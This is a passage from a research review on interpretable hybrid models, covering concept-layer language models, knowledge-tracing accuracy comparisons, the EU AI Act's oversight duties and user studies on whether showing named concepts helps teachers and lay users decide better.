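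The summary therefore contains all the information the decoder had about the student, whereas a model's written reasoning may omit information it used. But the summary doesn't explain how the decoder reached its prediction. With Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT), a teacher can follow the arithmetic from mastery to forecast. Here, the step from summary to prediction happens inside a language model, which also draws on whatever it has learned about students and questions in general.

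### Cognitive architectures that choose the action

A cognitive architecture can make that second half readable too. ACT-R, for example, stores facts in a memory and skills as if-then rules. Each fact has an activation that rises with use and fades with time. In its basic form,

activation = ln(sum over past uses of time since use^(−0.5)).

If the activation falls below a threshold, the simulated person fails to recall the fact. ACT-R then finds the rules whose "if" part matches the current situation and normally applies the one with the highest estimated usefulness. It updates these estimates with the same kind of equation that psychologists use to model learning from payouts. Suppose a simulated driver has one rule for braking behind a slow lorry, with a usefulness of 8, and another for overtaking it, with a usefulness of 5. The driver brakes, and anyone checking why can look up the rule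 and both numbers.

Writing such rules by hand is slow. *NL2CA* (2025) uses a language model to turn people's descriptions of their own experience into a formal logic for the order of events, and then into rules. A rule-based agent chooses its actions by matching what it perceives against these rules. The researchers examined this agent in driving simulations. The language model produces the rules before the agent makes any decisions, so if it mistranslates "I slow down until the lorry has passed", a driving instructor can find the faulty rule and correct it before the agent drives.

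*Cognitive LLMs* (2024) reverses these roles in LLM-ACTR, a system for making manufacturing decisions. Its developers first ran many ACT-R simulations of people learning a repeated decision task. They then combined intermediate values from the simulations with the last hidden layers of an open-source language model, and trained a classifier on the combination to make the decision. They report that the system makes better decisions than language models alone, and describe it as explainable. However, ACT-R only supplies features to the classifier, which can give them any weight, and no rule has to fire before the system acts. A manager who disagreed with an ACT-R rule could not count on changing the decision by changing the rule.

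An even looser design would put the cognitive architecture's recommendation in a language model's prompt, where it might not affect the model's output. To distinguish all these systems from one in which the architecture determines the action, researchers can reverse a rule that should matter and check whether the action changes.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) argue in *Rules or Weights?* that a language model cannot yet replace a cognitive model. They built CoXAM, a cognitive model that simulates how people use explanations of AI decisions. It stores facts in memory and chooses between reasoning strategies by weighing each one's chance of giving a correct answer against the time it would take. Explicit functions determine its behaviour, so a researcher can make recall harder and trace the effect. Bin Rawshan and colleagues say that language models can reproduce what people do but don't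 explicitly represent the mental processes involved, and that researchers can't control these models in the same way. Prompting a language model to imitate a certain person and write out its reasoning yields only "proxy explanations".

A language model can help write a traceable model without being one itself. NL2CA uses language models to write rules, and other researchers have used them to write short programs to explain human and animal choices. A traceable model can still be wrong. In the reward-learning experiments described earlier, the readable equation left out the effect of people's memory of past rewards.

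As a compromise, Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest using a language model in the part of CoXAM that selects a strategy, though they have not tested this. It would bring in broader knowledge but hide why a strategy was chosen, even if every later step remained visible. None of these proposals makes the language model itself easier to trace, because a developer would have to change how it computes its answers to do that.

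### A language model with a concept layer

The company Guide Labs has done this with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In an ordinary language model, the main network produces a list of numbers called the hidden state, and a final layer converts it into a score for every candidate word or part of a word. Steerling adds a concept layer between the two:

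1. It gives each of about 33,000 named concepts, such as a topic or a tone, an activation between 0 and 1.
2. It does the same for about 100,000 "discovered" concepts, which the model learns without labels.
3. It multiplies each activation by that concept's own list of numbers and adds up the results.
4. It adds a residual, which is whatever part of the hidden state the concepts failed to reproduce.

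Because the final layer only multiplies and adds, the score for any word splits exactly into three parts:

score = named concepts + discovered concepts + residual.

Later training limited the layer to the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest discovered ones, so an auditor has at most 160 concepts to examine at each position.

*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a design without a residual, in which every prediction has to go through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues report that leaving the residual out reduced the model's abilities too much, so including it was a compromise. However, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the residual from the trained model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. The residual may matter more for other tasks.

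Guide Labs named the concepts with an automatic system that grouped and labelled tags from millions of documents. In a small study, people rated how well a name fitted a concept's characteristic words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written. This supports the automatic names as descriptions of the words, but the study did not test whether the trained model uses each concept as its name suggests. To test this, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well the names matched the words that each concept promotes in Steerling. The ratings averaged 3.81 out of 5 after the last stage of training.

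### How much of an answer passes through named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure how much of a word's score comes from the concept layer:

share = (|named| + |discovered|) / (|named| + |discovered| + |residual|).

The bars mean that each part's sign is ignored. The average share was 85.1% after the first stage of training, 87.6% after the second and 89.3% after the third, when the model learned to follow instructions. The rest went through the residual, bypassing the concepts.

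The 89% includes discovered concepts, which have no names, as well as named ones, so named concepts may account for much less of an answer. For example, if the named concepts contribute 1 point to a word's score, the discovered ones 8 and the residual 1, the share is 90%, but the named concepts account for only 10%. Madsen and colleagues give no separate average for the named concepts, which is the figure an overseer would most need.

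Ignoring signs can also make the residual look less important than it is. Suppose the named concepts add 5 points, the discovered ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 1. The share is again 90%, but the final score is only 2, and half of that comes from the residual.

Some discovered concepts may be coherent enough to name. In Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, named concepts typically scored 0.35 to 0.45 on a measure of coherence and discovered ones 0.20 to 0.30, though the two groups' scores overlapped considerably. But someone has to interpret a discovered concept after training, which a built-in concept layer is meant to make unnecessary.

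The named concepts can leak too. Madsen and colleagues describe a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. To discourage this, they often replaced the model's own activations with the correct labels early in training, much as independent training does for a concept bottleneck. They phased out these replacements in the second stage because the finished model has no labels. Their measure of overlap between the named and discovered concepts then rose from 1.55 to 2.86 in the third stage. If a developer suppresses a named concept, some of its information may therefore remain in the discovered ones.

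A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable even if the labelled concepts had no effect on its decisions. The suggestion that they might have no effect seems too strong, because each concept's contribution is part of the score. But the label describes only what the concept was supposed to detect, and training on labels can't guarantee that the concept carries no other information.

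Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. The main network still computes the concept activations in a way nobody can read. If Steerling wrote a letter refusing a loan, an auditor might learn that a concept for financial risk raised the score of the word "unfortunately", but not why the network had activated that concept for this applicant. Deep-IRT has the same limitation.

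Corrections are also less direct than they appear in the formula. To strengthen a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's list of numbers to the hidden state in several layers of the main network, so the change passes through many opaque calculations before it reaches the concept layer. After the first stage of training, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers tried to activate them. The researchers then trained the model to respond to such changes.

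For 72 concepts, a language model scored the results from 0 to 2 on how strongly the concept appeared and how well the text read.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt, first stage | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Strengthening the concept, first stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Strengthening the concept, second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Strengthening a concept made it appear more clearly in the text than prompting for it did, but the text read worse. Even after the extra training, the combined score only matched what a plain prompt had achieved with the earlier version. An overseer who wants a different tone or topic may therefore do just as well by asking for it. The concept layer is more useful for showing which concepts contributed to an answer, as long as the overseer also sees how much came from the discovered concepts and the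 residual.

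## What the added structure costs in accuracy

Building a cognitive or clinical model into a network can make its predictions less accurate, because the network has less freedom to fit the data. In education, much of the loss first reported came from unequal comparisons, and the remaining gap is often a few hundredths of AUC. In medicine, the loss can be larger when the list of findings is incomplete or the model predicts them badly.

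### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison of the structured and unrestricted models changes only the structure. Researchers should train both models on data from the same people, give them the same information about each person, and score them in the same way. They should also do the same amount of tuning for each model, which means trying out settings such as the size of the network. If only the unrestricted model receives the time students took on earlier questions, for example, that extra information may explain why it is more accurate.

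A difference of 0.01 in AUC is small, equal to ranking one more pair of answers in 100 correctly. AUC also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are accurate. Halving every prediction would leave AUC unchanged, but a tutor that uses a fixed cut-off would make very different decisions.

Researchers usually test a model on new people from the population that supplied the training data, which can hide large differences between models. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained language models of different sizes to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Eight comparable models had almost the same error on new participants in familiar experiments (0.509 to 0.537), but their errors on unfamiliar experiments ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. In the depression study described earlier, changing the dataset reversed which model had the higher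 F1.

### How the gap between DKT and BKT shrank

The developers of deep knowledge tracing (DKT) reported an AUC of 0.86 for DKT on ASSISTments and 0.67 for their own run of standard Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT). In *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016) reran standard BKT and got 0.73. They suspected that the original study had pooled all the answers to calculate DKT's AUC, but had averaged the separate AUCs for each skill to get BKT's.

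Pooling predictions across skills usually gives a higher AUC than calculating it within each skill. If students answer 90 of 100 questions correctly on an easy skill and 40 of 100 on a hard one, a model could predict 90% for everyone on the first and 40% for everyone on the second. That model can't distinguish between students, so its AUC within each skill is 0.5. Its pooled AUC is 0.77 because it predicts higher values for the easier skill.

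Khajah and colleagues then suggested that DKT, unlike BKT, could give more weight to recent answers, use the order in which different skills appeared, detect similar skills and recognise generally strong students. To let BKT use the same patterns, they added an ability value for each student, a method for grouping similar exercises into skills, and a chance of forgetting a skill after each exercise, including exercises on other skills. If that chance is 5% and a student does two exercises on other skills between two fractions questions, she has three chances to forget fractions, so the probability that she forgets is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

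Adding forgetting alone raised BKT's AUC on ASSISTments from 0.73 to 0.83, so the missing forgetting term accounted for about half of the original gap and the scoring for about a third. With all three additions, BKT scored 0.75 against DKT's 0.76 on a college engineering course, 0.846 against 0.836 on Spanish exercises, and 0.80 against 0.75 on simulated students. For 50 skills, standard BKT has 200 parameters and DKT has about 250,000.

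*Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2019) objects that extending BKT in this way makes it somewhat less interpretable, because a machine rather than a teacher defines the skills. This is a fair criticism of the result on simulated students, where grouping the exercises produced most of the gain. It matters less on ASSISTments, where modeling forgetting closed most of the gap and the skills could keep the names experts gave them.

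### Answers that appeared twice

Part of DKT's lead on ASSISTments 2009 came from an error in the data. When a question required several skills, one release of the dataset recorded the student's answer once for each skill. A wrong answer to a question on fractions and percentages therefore appeared as two wrong answers in a row. A model could then predict the second answer by repeating the first. BKT gained less from the duplicates because it usually follows each skill separately, so the two copies go into different sequences.

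Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, counted 459,208 rows with a skill label in this release, of which 176,103 were repeats. They also found that a student's accuracy over the previous ten rows predicted correctness on first copies with an AUC of 0.674 and on repeated copies with an AUC of 0.965. They cite a 2016 analysis by Xiong and colleagues, in which removing the repeats lowered DKT's AUC from about 0.86 to between 0.73 and 0.75.

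Khajah and colleagues used the same division of the ASSISTments data as the original DKT study, so their comparison probably included the repeats too. This casts doubt on their finding that extended BKT reached an AUC of 0.90 and overtook DKT when they grouped individual exercises instead of skills. Both copies of an answer belong to the same exercise, so this version of BKT may also have been given some answers before it had to predict them.

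In *Back to the basics*, Wilson, Karklin and colleagues (2016) removed the repeats and found that DKT no longer had an advantage over models based on item response theory (IRT). A version of IRT that assumed related questions have similar difficulties did best on all three of their datasets. However, some of IRT's lead may have come from more detailed labels. The IRT models could use a separate label for every question, while Wilson and colleagues could not train DKT with labels that detailed on the two larger datasets.

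### Small and large datasets

Gervet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *When is Deep Learning the Best Approach to Knowledge Tracing?*, compared the main types of model on nine datasets, using the same data preparation for all of them. Their best structured model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted quantities and passes the total through a sigmoid:

P(correct) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty + overall practice + practice on the required skills).

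The two practice terms depend on how many questions the student has already answered correctly and how many incorrectly. The model has the kind of readable sum that many hybrids add to a neural network, but it has no neural network itself. The table shows the AUC of this model and of DKT, the median number of students who attempted each question, and the median number of answers per student.

| Dataset | Students per question | Answers per student | Logistic model | DKT |
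|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra I 2005–06 | 1 | 581 | 0.831 | 0.821 |
| Bridge to Algebra 2006–07 | 4 | 1,373 | 0.803 | 0.790 |
| ASSISTments 2009 | 10 | 32 | 0.772 | 0.757 |
| ASSISTments 2012 | 22 | 59 | 0.751 | 0.771 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 90 | 489 | 0.714 | 0.770 |
| College engineering course | 136 | 635 | 0.819 | 0.829 |
| Squirrel AI (maths) | 137 | 154 | 0.765 | 0.772 |
| Spanish exercises | 178 | 2,924 | 0.863 | 0.832 |
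| ASSISTments 2015 | 1,143 | 31 | 0.702 | 0.731 |

The logistic model did better on datasets where few students had attempted each question, because DKT fitted noise in the training data. DKT did better on most of the other datasets. The Spanish data were an exception, apparently because DKT retains information poorly over thousands of answers. Gervet and colleagues also trained both models on different amounts of the Squirrel AI data. DKT became more accurate than the logistic model only once the training data reached about a million answers. A school with a small course might therefore lose no accuracy by choosing the more readable logistic model.

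The largest gap, 0.056 on ASSISTments 2017, arose partly because that dataset includes repeated attempts at the same question, while the logistic model was designed for first attempts. With first attempts only, the gap fell to 0.016. But DKT does seem to learn from the order of the answers. When Gervet and colleagues trained a separate DKT for each skill, so that it couldn't use answers about other skills, it still beat the logistic model on ASSISTments 2017 and the engineering course.

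### Giving both models the same information

Padi and colleagues directly tested how much the inputs matter. Their main model, XGBoost, adds up the outputs of up to 300 small decision trees and uses 13 features, such as the student's past accuracy on the skill, the time since they last practised it and the question's difficulty. They removed the repeated answers from ASSISTments 2009 and compared XGBoost with DKT and other models.

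| Model | Information it receives | AUC, ASSISTments 2009 | AUC, ASSISTments 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DKT | Skills and past answers | 0.720 | 0.700 |
| XGBoost | Five summaries of skills and past answers | 0.717 | 0.697 |
| DKT | Skills, past answers and all 13 features | 0.723 | 0.708 |
| Logistic regression | All 13 features | 0.754 | 0.756 |
| XGBoost | All 13 features | 0.786 | 0.777 |

XGBoost seems to beat DKT by 0.06 to 0.08 AUC when it uses all 13 of its features, but the two are almost equal when given the same information. Padi and colleagues therefore withdrew an earlier claim that their model had a large advantage. One of the features, the time taken to give the current answer, would not be available to a tutor predicting that answer in advance. Without it, XGBoost's AUC falls only to 0.775 and 0.771.

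DKT gained little from the extra features, but Padi and colleagues added them through one simple layer and did not tune any of the models, so deep networks may still be able to use them.

The logistic regression is more relevant to the loss of accuracy from added structure. It received the same 13 features as XGBoost, and a teacher could read the weight on each one. Its AUC was lower than XGBoost's by 0.032 on the 2009 data and 0.021 on the 2012 data. That is a noticeable loss, but the logistic regression still outperformed every version of DKT in the study.

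#### Removing features and retraining

Padi and colleagues acknowledge that XGBoost isn't interpretable by construction, because nobody can follow hundreds of trees at once. They explain its predictions afterwards with TreeSHAP, which divides the difference between a prediction and a reference value among the features. To test these explanations, they ranked the features by their average share, removed the highest-ranked ones, trained a new model on the rest and measured how far AUC fell. They then did the same with randomly chosen features.

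On the 2012 data, removing the top five features and retraining lowered AUC from 0.777 to 0.647, while removing five random features lowered it to 0.750 on average. Retraining matters because a model that has never seen blanks may fail on them for that reason alone. But if two features carry the same information, the retrained model can rely on one when the other is missing, even if the original model relied heavily on the missing one. The test therefore shows which information is hard to replace, and only indirectly what the original model used.

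Two older ways of ranking the features did about as well as TreeSHAP, so the result supports sensible rankings in general. The result is also averaged over many students, and Padi and colleagues did not test whether the explanation for any single student was faithful.

The feature-removal test did help find a mistake. In an early version, Padi and colleagues calculated a question's difficulty from every answer except the one they wanted to predict. If students got 6 of 10 answers right, leaving out a right answer gives 5/9 and leaving out a wrong one gives 6/9. The model could therefore learn to infer the omitted answer from the difficulty value, which lowered its AUC on new students from about 0.77 to 0.63. The test failed until they corrected the calculation.

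### Complete and incomplete lists of medical findings

A concept bottleneck can lose accuracy because its list leaves out relevant findings or because it predicts the listed findings badly. The knee X-ray model described earlier had a nearly complete list and was slightly more accurate than an unrestricted network.

Concept lists that a machine compiles and labels offer no such assurance. In the comparison by Hu and colleagues, a bottleneck built on such a list lost 5.5 percentage points of accuracy on the skin lesions in HAM10000, but only about two points on lung scans from people tested for Covid-19. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to information in the images that the concepts don't cover.

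The bird photographs give a rough idea of how much the number of attributes affects accuracy. An independently trained bottleneck identified 76% of the birds in a study with 112 attributes and 48% in another with 22. The studies may have differed in other ways, but the 28-point gap is hard to explain without the missing attributes.

The lung-nodule model shows how a developer could separate the two causes. Correcting its six predicted properties raised its AUC from 0.8425 to about 0.89, compared with 0.9079 for the unrestricted network. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from predicting the properties badly, and less than a third from what the six properties leave out. Training the first part of the model to predict these properties better would probably help more than adding new ones. The estimate is rough, because radiologists also supplied the malignancy ratings, and their judgement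 of a nodule's properties may have influenced those ratings.

### Using a flexible network as a reference point

Even someone who never intends to use an opaque network can learn from its accuracy. People's choices are partly unpredictable, so a cognitive model that predicts 70% of them correctly might be poor or close to the best possible. A flexible network trained on the same data gives a rough estimate of how much is predictable. If the network reaches 85%, the cognitive model is missing something, but if it reaches only 71%, the cognitive model has little room to improve on that task.

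The network can also show where the theory falls short. Oh and Gobet describe a method by Agrawal and colleagues that compares the network's prediction with the theory's for each choice. Suppose BKT gives a student a 90% chance of success after a two-month break, a network gives her 55%, and she answers wrongly. One wrong answer proves little, since a student with a 90% chance still fails one time in ten. But if the network's predictions after long breaks are consistently lower than BKT's and more accurate, BKT probably needs a better account of forgetting.

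Oh and Gobet cite two large-scale examples. Peterson and colleagues trained a network on about 13,000 choices between gambles and found patterns that all 21 existing theories had missed. Kuperwajs and colleagues used 82.8 million moves from a board game to find systematic errors in a model of how people plan. On a smaller scale, Khajah and colleagues used DKT's lead in accuracy over BKT to identify what BKT lacked.

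Matching a network used as a reference point doesn't prove that a theory is complete, because the network can miss patterns too. The network can also succeed through shortcuts that have little to do with how people think. To check for this, Oh and Gobet hid what participants saw and what outcomes they received, but left their earlier choices visible. The models lost 75.7% of the information they had learned, so they weren't simply continuing a pattern of choices. Oh and Gobet trust these models as reference points only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

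### Labels, upkeep and unequal coverage

Gervet and colleagues found that on most datasets, a table of skills made by experts added little to the accuracy of predictions, so accuracy alone may not justify paying for one. The main reason to pay for one is to help with oversight.

Structured models can also take more work to build and maintain. Khajah and colleagues acknowledge that DKT needed no analysis of the subject, while they had to find and fix each of BKT's limitations separately. Yeung notes that extensions to BKT often require considerable manual design and computing time. In tests by Gervet and colleagues, extended BKT took days to train on large datasets, while DKT and logistic regression each took under two minutes. *Automated Search Improves Logistic Knowledge Tracing* notes that someone who knows both the statistics and the subject often has to redesign logistic models for each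 new subject or tutoring system. It proposes automating the search for a good design.

Gervet and colleagues suggest avoiding the trade-off by using two models. The most accurate model would choose the exercises, even if it is opaque, and a readable one would help designers improve the course. This makes sense for course design but not for oversight, because correcting the readable model would not change which exercises the other model chooses.

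Another kind of hybrid saves accuracy by giving only some people a readable decision. It applies a short list of rules to the people they cover and sends everyone else to a black box. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, give an example that predicts reoffending:

1. No past crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend.
2. More than five past crimes and aged 24 to 30: will reoffend.
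3. One to three past crimes and aged 30 or over: will not reoffend.
4. Anyone else: use a random forest, a large collection of decision trees.

This model cannot give a readable decision for any defendant aged 20. To measure such differences between groups, Jabbar Zare and colleagues calculate the share of each group that the rules cover and subtract the lowest share from the highest. If the rules cover 80% of older defendants and 30% of younger ones, the gap is 0.5.

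Researchers tested four methods that use readable rules for some people and a black box for the rest. Using data on reoffending, income and employment, they compared the share of people covered by the rules across age, gender and racial groups. Some gaps between groups were close to 1, meaning the rules covered nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. One method's rules generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of other defendants. The gaps were usually largest when the rules and the black box each handled a substantial share of people. Equally accurate models also often gave readable decisions to different people.

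Jabbar Zare and colleagues then rejected any set of rules with a gap above 0.05 in the training data. This greatly reduced the gaps on new data with little effect on accuracy, though it did not make the treatment of individuals less arbitrary. Developers of neural hybrids could run a similar check, for example by testing whether the unnamed residual in a language model with a concept layer contributes more to decisions about some groups than others.

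### Reported differences across the designs

The table collects results from this section and earlier ones. In the last column, a plus sign means the structured model did better. The rows use different data, measures and comparison models, so readers can't use them to rank the designs. The Spanish and ASSISTments 2017 rows are the two extremes from Gervet and colleagues.

| Structured design | Data and measure | Structured model | Comparison | Difference |
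|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRT formula as output layer, Yeung | ASSISTments 2009, AUC | 0.8165 | 0.8161, same network without it | +0.0004 |
| BKT with three extensions, Khajah and colleagues | Engineering course, AUC | 0.75 | 0.76, DKT | −0.01 |
| Logistic model, Gervet and colleagues | Spanish exercises, AUC | 0.863 | 0.832, DKT | +0.031 |
| Logistic model, Gervet and colleagues | ASSISTments 2017, AUC | 0.714 | 0.770, DKT | −0.056 |
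| Logistic regression, Padi and colleagues | ASSISTments 2012, AUC | 0.756 | 0.777, XGBoost with the same inputs | −0.021 |
| Equation of learning and forgetting, Kostanian and Beklaryan | ASSISTments 2009, AUC | 0.682 | 0.758, DKT | −0.076 |
| Written summary of the student, Berthon and van der Schaar | Eedi, AUC | 0.67 | 0.76, same language model without it | −0.09 |
| Ten knee findings, Koh and colleagues | Knee X-rays, error in grades | 0.418 | 0.441, unrestricted network | +0.023 |
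| Six nodule properties, Parveen and Zia | Lung scans, AUC | 0.8425 | 0.9079, unrestricted network | −0.065 |
| Automatically labelled concepts, Hu and colleagues | HAM10000, accuracy | 93.61% | 99.13%, unrestricted network | −5.52 points |
| Nine depression symptoms, Nguyen and colleagues | Familiar Reddit data (TRT), F1 | 0.64 | 0.82, unrestricted model | −0.18 |
| Nine depression symptoms, Nguyen and colleagues | New Reddit data (TRT to eRisk), F1 | 0.41 | 0.15, unrestricted model | +0.26 |

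## Whether teachers, clinicians and other users decide better

A small loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if seeing the named quantities helps the person in charge make better decisions. Few researchers have tested this with people, and their results are mixed. Named quantities can raise users' trust and sense of understanding, but they less reliably help users catch a system's mistakes. Researchers have hardly measured outcomes for real students or patients.

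### What European law requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act imposes extra requirements on AI systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems that evaluate what students have learned and use the result to steer their learning, so an AI tutor that decides when a student may move on probably counts. Medical AI is usually high-risk when it is part of a regulated medical device. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes continuing human oversight as a condition for using diagnostic AI under the Act.

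Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly and override it. The design must also help these people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. The article doesn't require a concept layer or any particular kind of model.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, and the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the new dates. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in education, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, a year later. The education duties were delayed mainly because the technical standards for showing compliance were not ready. Cooley also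 lists 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may matter for state schools and public hospitals.

A hybrid can make these duties easier to meet, because the overseer can interpret and override something specific, such as a mastery estimate or a list of findings. But a teacher could have all the information and controls that Article 14 calls for and still not make better decisions. She might trust the system more without understanding it better, and even a good understanding might not help her notice its mistakes.

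### Teachers with and without mastery estimates

Khalid and colleagues tested whether teachers choose better exercises when they can see estimates of a student's ability. They compared Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) and performance factors analysis, which provide such estimates, with deep knowledge tracing (DKT), which doesn't. Before involving any teachers, they let each model teach simulated students on its own.

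Each simulated student had to learn two skills from four tasks. Tasks 1 and 2 trained one skill each, while tasks 3 and 4 trained both. Task 3 was the easiest. The student's ability in each skill started at 0 and rose after every attempt at a task that trained it, twice as much after a success as after a failure on the same task. The student had mastered the material once both abilities passed 1.5.

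Task 4 was the best choice because it trained both skills, and because students learned more from hard tasks. For example, if the formula linking ability to success has a slope of 1, a beginner's total ability rises by an average of 0.78 after task 4, 0.63 after task 3 and 0.46 after task 1 or 2.

Each model chose the task with the highest expected gain:

expected gain = P(success) × gain after success + P(failure) × gain after failure.

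BKT and performance factors analysis calculate the gains from their own ability estimates. For DKT, Khalid and colleagues instead had to use the expected change in its predictions for all four tasks.

DKT predicted answers slightly more accurately than BKT (71.9% against 70.4%), but its students needed a median of 14 tasks to reach mastery, compared with 6 for the other two models. It ended the lesson before mastery in 24% of runs, and in most runs it never ended the lesson, so the researchers stopped it after 30 tasks. A better substitute for DKT's missing ability estimate might have narrowed this gap, but the result shows that a model can predict answers well and still be a poor basis for choosing exercises.

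Khalid and colleagues then had 12 people who taught at a university research institute make the decisions. The lessons were about training camels for space travel, so the teachers couldn't draw on knowledge of a real subject. Each teacher taught nine simulated students, three with each model, without knowing which model was in use. The screen always showed the student's past results and predicted chance of success on each task. With BKT and performance factors analysis, it also showed a graph of the student's estimated abilities.

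| Model | Tasks to mastery, model decides | Tasks to mastery, teacher decides | Model stopped too early | Teacher stopped too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BKT | 6 | 8 | 0% | 16% |
| Performance factors analysis | 6 | 7 | 0% | 5% |
| DKT | 14 | 7 | 24% | 3% |

Teachers using DKT needed half as many tasks as DKT had needed on its own, while teachers using BKT needed two more than BKT had. DKT was the worst of the models at teaching alone, but it did no worse than the others once teachers chose the tasks. Teachers using DKT chose task 4 much more often, although nothing on the screen recommended it.

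The evidence that the BKT graph did harm is weak. Khalid and colleagues had predicted that it would help, but they report a one-sided test for harm, with a p-value of about 0.047. A two-sided test would give about 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference in early stopping is also based on very few lessons, since each model was used in only 36, and 16% and 3% of those are about six lessons and one.

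The teachers nevertheless preferred the models with graphs. They rated both at about 60 out of 100 for usability, and DKT at about 50. On a questionnaire about trust in automated systems, both models got higher scores for how well the teachers understood the system, and performance factors analysis got a higher score for how well it performed. If the researchers had measured only these opinions, they would have concluded that the ability estimates helped.

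Khalid and colleagues consider three explanations. The graphs may have overloaded the teachers, but that fits poorly with the higher usability ratings. Teachers may have trusted the graphs too much, which would explain why they stopped early with BKT, whose estimates tended to be too optimistic, but not why they chose worse tasks. They may also have misread the graphs, since they often picked tasks that trained only one skill. A teacher who sees the skills plotted separately could plausibly work on the weaker one alone, even when a joint task would teach more.

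The study is limited by its participants, who taught at university level and had relatively little experience. They also saw only right and wrong answers, whereas a classroom teacher would see the student's working too. Khalid and colleagues suggest that a better interface might have changed the result. The teachers had no reason to question the simulated students' results, but a teacher with real students may know that one was ill or guessing.

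### Showing the findings behind a label

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 705 people recruited online. Participants in one study classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and those in the other classified photographs of sparrows as one of two species. A concept bottleneck model based each answer on six concepts, such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds.

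The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four levels of support. The first group worked alone, the second saw only the model's answer, the third saw the answer and the concepts, and the fourth could also change the concepts and watch the answer update. Everyone classified ten items, chosen so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two.

| Support | Emails classified correctly | Birds classified correctly |
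|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

For emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of support than alone, with no significant difference between the three. For birds, they did significantly better than alone only with the two versions that included concepts, and neither version was significantly better than seeing only the answer. The model alone would have scored 80% on these items, only two or three points below people working with the concepts.

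#### Catching the model's mistakes

In the email study, when the model was wrong, people who saw only its answer were right 55% of the time, while people who also saw the concepts were right 68% of the time. This is the clearest evidence that named quantities can help an overseer resist bad advice. The model was wrong on only two emails in ten, so the 13-point gain added less than three points to overall accuracy.

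The bird study doesn't repeat this result. Each person saw eight correct answers from the model and two wrong ones, so accuracy on the wrong ones can be estimated from the reported averages. The estimates suggest that people were right about 69% of the time when working alone, 55% with the model's answer and 50% with the answer and concepts. Rounding could shift each estimate by about five points, and Bogani and colleagues found no significant differences on these birds. But there is no sign that seeing the concepts helped people spot the model's mistakes. When the model was right, they were 90% accurate, compared with 74% for people working alone.

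People who could edit the concepts were right on 60% of the birds that the model got wrong. That is higher than the estimate for people who could only look at the concepts, but no better than the estimate for people with no AI.

#### Who edited the concepts, and whether it helped

Participants were more likely to edit a concept if the model had detected it wrongly. For birds, they changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correctly detected ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. Most concepts are usually correct, so even a low rate of unnecessary edits can cancel out the useful ones. If every edit was meant as a correction, edits would fix more concepts than they spoiled only if the model had got more than 13% of the concepts wrong for birds, or 29% for emails. Some participants may have changed a concept just to see what would happen, so these thresholds are rough.

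Editing was associated with better decisions only in the bird study, where participants were right in 88% of the trials in which they edited something and 79% of the others. In the email study, they were right in 82% and 83%, respectively. Participants chose when to edit, so the bird study doesn't prove that editing caused the difference.

About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy on birds to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer, but those who remained may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the whole result, because excluding people who never edited made no such difference for emails. That is reasonable, but effort might matter more when looking for a visible stripe than when judging an email's tone.

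In both studies, the people who edited also gave the model slightly lower ratings than people who saw only its answer when asked whether it could outperform a novice, but overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups. In Khalid and colleagues' study, the ability estimates raised trust without improving decisions, whereas in the bird study, the people who decided best were more doubtful about the model, perhaps because editing had shown them its mistakes.

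Bogani and colleagues conclude that a concept bottleneck is most likely to help when people find the task difficult, can easily identify the concepts and actively use them. The first two conditions come from comparing only two tasks, which also differed in other ways. An experiment that varied task difficulty and concept clarity separately would test these two conditions better.

None of this evidence shows how a particular hospital's doctors would perform. Bogani and colleagues describe an earlier study by Furby and colleagues (2025), in which people with dermatology expertise used a concept bottleneck to classify images. The study had no group that worked without the model or saw only the model's answer, so it couldn't show how much the concepts helped.

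### What clinicians gain from explanations

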